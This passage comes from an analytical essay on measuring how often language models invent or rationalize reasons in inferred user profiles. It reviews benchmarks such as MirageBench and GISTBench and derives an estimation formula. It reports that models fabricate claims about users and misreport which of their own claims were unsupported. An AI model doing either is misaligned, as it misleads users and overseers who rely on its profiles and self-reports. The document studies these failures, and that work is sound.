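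Some reasons in a profile are too vague to fail a test. When Wojtowicz and colleagues ask a model for reasons to choose a film, they require general preferences, such as a taste for satirical humour, and exclude quality judgements such as "It has better acting". If a profile states that a woman chooses films with better acting, an evaluator can't test it without first deciding which film has the better acting. Reasons like this need to be counted separately, because counting them as successes would lower the measured rate of rationalization.

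The rate also depends on whether you count reasons or profiles. If every profile contains ten reasons and one of them is a rationalization, then 10 percent of the reasons are rationalizations, but 100 percent of the profiles contain one.

*Recon* (Zhu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2026) uses "rationalization" more broadly, to mean any explanation a model writes after seeing what the person did. By that definition, every reason in an inferred profile is a rationalization, including the true ones in Mara's Profile B. The paper's example is someone who orders orange juice in a café. "I was feeling thirsty" fits the order but would fit an order of water at least as well, while "I like orange juice" explains the choice of drink.

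Zhu and colleagues' method has a model write four explanations of something a person said, then keeps the one that best helps a model reconstruct the remark without seeing it. They tested this on eight people: two US Supreme Court justices, two British prime ministers, two podcast hosts and two Reddit users. When added to examples of a person's past remarks, the selected explanations gave better predictions of new remarks than unselected ones in 54.7 percent of comparisons, excluding ties. With a judge model from another company, the figure was 52.1 percent. Selecting explanations this way therefore helps a little, but these percentages only compare predictions, so they don't show how many explanations were wrong.

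### MirageBench's count of unsupported claims

*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) introduces MirageBench, a benchmark that measures how often models make claims about users that go beyond what the users have told them. The benchmark uses 150 invented personas, each with 15 attributes such as occupation, diet and living situation. Fifty personas match common stereotypes, fifty defy them and fifty do neither.

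Twelve models saw only three facts about each persona, written as casual remarks. One persona, for example, is a software engineer at a Seattle startup who went rock climbing last weekend and whose cat knocked over the morning coffee. The models then performed six tasks for each persona: write a dating profile, plan a weekend in an unfamiliar city, write a letter of recommendation, choose a $100 birthday gift, describe the user's home and guess what stresses the user most. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.7, extracted 143,616 claims about the users from the responses and sorted them into four categories.

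| Category | Example | Average share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded: restates a fact | Enjoys rock climbing | 25.9% |
| Reasonable: takes one common-sense step from a fact | Might be a night owl, after a remark about watching anime until 4 a.m. | 32.5% |
| Stereotype: relies on what a group is like | Has a modern, functional apartment, because the user is a software engineer | 10.5% |
| Fabricated: has no basis in the facts | Wants to meet someone who shares a passion for adventure | 31.1% |

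Sun and colleagues call stereotyped and fabricated claims "over-inference". It made up 41.6 percent of a model's claims on average, ranging from 35.1 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7 percent for Qwen3-8B. Claude Opus 4.6 had the second-lowest rate, but the judge was a model from the same family and might have favoured it. They didn't try a second judge model.

One person labeled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's answers. The annotator and the judge agreed 95 percent of the time on whether a claim was over-inference. In most of the disagreements, the judge had accepted a claim as reasonable and the annotator hadn't. Applying the annotator's verdicts to the average shares in the table gives an over-inference rate of about 46 percent, so if anything, the judge slightly undercounted over-inference.

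The rate depended heavily on the task, at 27 percent for the birthday gift and 58 percent for the description of the user's home (the paper's summary gives 59). A model can choose a gift for a climber from the facts alone, but it can't describe her home without inventing details. A convincing letter of recommendation also has to mention achievements, and the three facts contained few that an employer would care about. The benchmark therefore partly measures what happens when a user asks a model to make things up.

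The standard for fabrication was also strict. One response to the request for a weekend itinerary implied that the user was planning a weekend trip. The judge and the annotator both classified this as fabricated because none of the three facts was about travel. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their rates for such tasks are upper bounds.

In a separate test, Sun and colleagues asked the models to list what they could infer from the three facts, which is closer to writing a profile. The judge found only 0.7 to 4.6 percent of these inferences incorrect. The researchers see the large gap between the two tests as a sign that models make claims they would label unwarranted if asked. That may be right, but the tests also used different standards. For example, the claim that a climber likes sushi is unsupported, but nothing in the three facts makes it incorrect.

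A claim that goes beyond the evidence may still be true. Engineers do sometimes live in modern apartments, for example. The judge counted unsupported claims as over-inference even when they were correct, so the over-inference rate was higher for personas that matched stereotypes (44.8 percent) than for those that defied them (37.0 percent), even though guesses based on stereotypes should be right more often for the first group. The judge also compared each claim with the persona's full list of attributes, but Sun and colleagues don't report how many of the unsupported claims were correct.

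MirageBench can't provide a rationalization rate even for its own personas. The models read facts rather than choices, so there were no past choices for a reason to explain and no new ones to test it on.

Its results do suggest that false statements could stay in a stored profile for a long time. In a pilot with two personas, the models updated a profile after each of eight messages. GPT-5.5 ended with an average of 125 inferred attributes and removed only 0.4 percent of them per round. It kept "urban professional lifestyle" even after the user described visiting a big city for the first time for fun. But the prompt told the models to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them.

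### Asking models which claims they invented

Models do not seem to identify their own unsupported claims reliably, so a developer cannot estimate the rate just by asking them. Sun and colleagues had each model list the claims in its own responses and sort them into the same four categories. Qwen3-8B classified 13 percent of its claims as over-inference, the lowest share of any model, but the judge's figure for it was the highest, at 49 percent. Kimi K2.5 reported the most over-inference, at 58 percent, while the judge's figure for it was 43 percent.

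Across the twelve models, the judge tended to find more over-inference in those that reported less of it. The rank correlation was −0.60, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. With only twelve models, the 95 percent interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, so there may be no relationship. Without the two models that reported the least over-inference, Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, the correlation in the published figures is only −0.33.

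Sun and colleagues suggest that some models are stricter than others when they label their own claims. The model with the lowest self-reported rate was the worst of the twelve by the judge's count.

Self-assessment works better within a single model. Given one response with an over-inference rate above the model's median and one below it, the model's own assessment ranks them correctly 58 to 83 percent of the time, depending on the model. A developer could use it to decide which responses to check first. But the models and the judge didn't count the same claims. GPT-5.5 listed about 34 per response, and the judge found about 12.

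Better self-assessment wouldn't expose a rationalization like Profile A, because a model that rechecked "wants short answers" against Mara's history could truthfully report that seven of her eight choices support it.

### GISTBench's check against engagement records

The benchmark by Fostiropoulos and colleagues is closer to profile inference because it starts from behaviour. A model reads up to 100 interactions at a time, such as likes, long views and skips, then names the user's interests and cites items as evidence. A judge model discards irrelevant citations. An interest passes if the remaining items include at least two deliberate actions (such as likes), three long views, or one deliberate action and two long views. It fails if they also include more than three skips or more than two dislikes. The prompt includes these requirements.

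The benchmark groups interests into 325 categories so that a model can't raise its score by naming basketball in several ways. It measures groundedness with precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's categories that pass, with partial credit if only some of the interests in a category pass. Recall compares the model's passing categories with all the passing categories that any of the tested models found for the same user.

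Another measure, specificity, penalizes interests that would describe almost anyone. The judge receives the name of an interest and 50 items, at most five of which the model cited, and tries to pick out the cited ones. In the paper's example, it finds three of the four items cited for "NBA Basketball Highlights", but it would have much more trouble with "Entertainment".

Fostiropoulos and colleagues tested eight open models, none of them among the strongest available today. Much of the testing used artificial users, each assembled from the records of at least ten real people with similar interests. GPT-OSS-120B did best overall on these users, with 78 percent precision and 61 percent recall. DeepSeek-R1 was more precise (82 percent) but found fewer of their interests (44 percent). The researchers also tested the models on 593 real people who had reported their interests in a survey.

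| Model | Groundedness precision | Groundedness recall | Specificity | Named interests that matched the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.3% | 33.7% | 83.3% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.0% | 26.1% | 80.6% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 32.7% | 76.7% | 49.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 31.6% | 26.5% | 87.8% | 59.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B | 25.2% | 21.4% | 83.3% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 25.0% | 26.9% | 84.8% | 57.1% |
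| Qwen2-7B | 19.3% | 12.5% | 46.7% | 43.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (20 users only) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 48.0% |

Precision was much lower on the real people, but an interest that fails the check isn't necessarily false. Only 32 percent of GPT-OSS-120B's categories passed, while 59 percent of its interests matched what people had said about themselves. Across all the datasets, nearly all the failed interests lacked enough positive evidence, and only 1 to 23 percent, depending on the model, had too much negative evidence. GPT-OSS-120B's precision on the artificial users rose from 74 to 89 percent when Fostiropoulos and colleagues gave it 200 interactions at a time instead of 50.

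The researchers cite a correlation of 0.67 with the survey as validation of their measures. This is a rank correlation across the eight models, not the 593 people, so it shows that models with better groundedness and specificity also tended to match the survey better. Much of it comes from the two smallest models, which rank last on both the measures and agreement with the survey. Among the other six, the published figures give a correlation of at most about 0.2. The benchmark can therefore separate weak models from capable ones, but the survey provides little evidence that a high score for one user means the profile is true.

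### Why these figures can't be averaged

Other measurements look far more reassuring. For *PersonaFactor* (2026), two graduate students checked 200 reasons that a model had inferred from users' histories, queries and responses, and judged 98 percent of them valid. *SimInter* (Shahabi, Roshandel and colleagues, 2026) builds profiles of film viewers, and human annotators found at least partial support for 94.3 percent of the claims they checked.

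However, the support that Shahabi and colleagues counted came from an interview between two language models, one of which played the user. Another model had already excluded answers that it flagged as seriously inconsistent with the real user's records. It checked for "invented rationalizations", which are plausible justifications for preferences that those records don't show. A claim based on an invented answer that got past this filter would still count as supported.

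The same personas can score differently depending on what a judge is asked about their evidence. Choi and colleagues had a judge model score personas written by GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5. Scores averaged 0.90 to 0.96 for how well the cited evidence matched the persona, but only 0.61 to 0.77 for whether it directly supported the persona's label and descriptions. They also trained their own model with and without a reward for direct support. Without the reward, the support score fell from 0.89 to 0.84, while success at predicting what users would do next fell only from 0.74 to 0.73.

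The next table restates several results as failure rates and adds the share of displayed interests that users of Meta's system rejected.

| Source | What it counts | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Claims in responses to six tasks | Goes beyond three facts | 41.6% |
| Fostiropoulos and colleagues | Interest categories, best model on real users | Too little evidence, or too much against | 42.7% |
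| Guo and colleagues | Interests left after filtering | The user rejects it | 11.5% |
| Shahabi and colleagues | Claims in profiles built from filtered interviews | No support in a simulated interview | 5.7% |
| *PersonaFactor* | Reasons inferred from a user's data | Two annotators find it invalid | 2% |

The five rates average 21 percent, but that average doesn't measure how often any one thing happens. None of the checks tests a reason on new choices. "Wants short answers" could pass every check, because most of Mara's choices support it and she might accept it. A model that guessed "wants answers that commit" without reading her choices would fail most of the checks, although the statement is true. The rationalization rate could therefore be higher or lower than any figure in the table.

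### Estimating the rate from predictions

An evaluator could estimate the rate by testing many stated reasons, each on new choices to which it applies. Suppose that a share $r$ of them are rationalizations, which predict 50 percent of the choices correctly, and that the rest are true and predict at the consistency ceiling $a$. The average accuracy is then

$$m=0.5\,r+a(1-r),\qquad\text{so}\qquad r=\frac{a-m}{a-0.5}.$$

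With a ceiling of 0.80 and an observed accuracy of 0.68, the estimated share of rationalizations is 0.12/0.30, or 40 percent.

Randomized histories can't replace this calculation, because they don't show how often a model's reasons are false when it describes real people.

The estimate is imprecise even if the assumptions hold. With 100 reasons and ten choices for each, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so the true rate could be from 27 to 53 percent. The ceiling adds more uncertainty, because the repeated judgments of AI answers described earlier place it between 69 and 88 percent. With an accuracy of 68 percent, those limits give rates of 5 and 53 percent.

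People may be more consistent in other domains. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), 13 people reviewed their choices between pairs of app screens to explain them, and left 92.7 percent unchanged. If these had been blind repeats, the ceiling would be about 96 percent and the estimated rate 61 percent. But reviewing their earlier choices probably made the participants look more consistent than they were.

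The assumptions about accuracy matter even more. In the next table, the ceiling is always 80 percent.

| What the reasons are like | Average accuracy | Actual share of rationalizations | Estimate from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% are unrelated to the choices and the rest are true | 68% | 40% | 40% |
| Each is true for only 60% of the choices it is tested on | 68% | None is wholly false | 40% |
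| All are true, but each has only a weak influence | 68% | 0% | 40% |
| All are false, but each accompanies the true reason in 95% of pairs | 77% | 100% | 10% |
| 20% are false and predict the wrong option four times in five | 68% | 20% | 40% |

The most serious problem is that the same accuracy could occur if every reason were partly right. Suppose each profile says that the user wants short answers, but this is true only at work, where 60 percent of the test choices are made. The reason predicts 80 percent of the choices at work and 50 percent elsewhere, or 68 percent overall. The formula's 40 percent is then the share of choices to which the reasons do not apply, not the share of reasons that are false. The developer should add "at work" to every profile rather than look for 40 percent of the reasons to delete.

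An evaluator can distinguish these cases by how much the reasons' scores vary. With ten choices per reason, the standard deviation of the scores is about 20 percentage points if 40 percent of the reasons are unrelated to the choices and the rest are true, and about 15 points if every reason has an accuracy of 68 percent. A sample of 100 reasons is usually enough to detect the difference.

Single reasons are harder to classify. If the evaluator accepts every reason that predicts at least seven of its ten choices, 17 percent of the unrelated reasons will pass by luck and 12 percent of the fully true ones will fail. Reasons can also be true to different degrees, with no natural cutoff, so the rate of rationalizations would depend on how accurate the evaluator requires a reason to be. Publishing every reason's score would let readers choose their own threshold.

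The formula assumes that rationalizations predict correctly 50 percent of the time, which is wrong for reasons such as Profile A. If every reason were like Profile A, all of them would be false, but the formula would estimate that only 10 percent were rationalizations. On diagnostic pairs, the formula overestimates the rate, because Profile A does much worse than chance when its prediction conflicts with Profile B's. A few such reasons lower the average accuracy as much as a larger number of unrelated ones. To estimate the rate, the evaluator should use pairs that differ in the attribute the reason cites but are equal in the likely alternatives. Mara would pick the shorter of two equally committed answers about half the time, as the formula assumes.

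But in such pairs, the user in the previous section who slightly preferred warm answers would pick the warmer answer only about 60 percent of the time. The formula would count two thirds of such reasons as rationalizations, even though all of them were true.

The predictor's own knowledge can also distort the result. If the predictor is right 60 percent of the time when given reasons from other people's profiles, the evaluator should replace 0.5 in the formula with 0.6, which raises the estimate from 40 to 60 percent.

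The same problem prevents us from applying the formula to most published accuracies. Zhang and colleagues reported an accuracy of 54.0 percent for one judge model. With a ceiling of 80 percent, the formula would imply that 87 percent of the personas were rationalizations, but that judge was only slightly more accurate without any persona.
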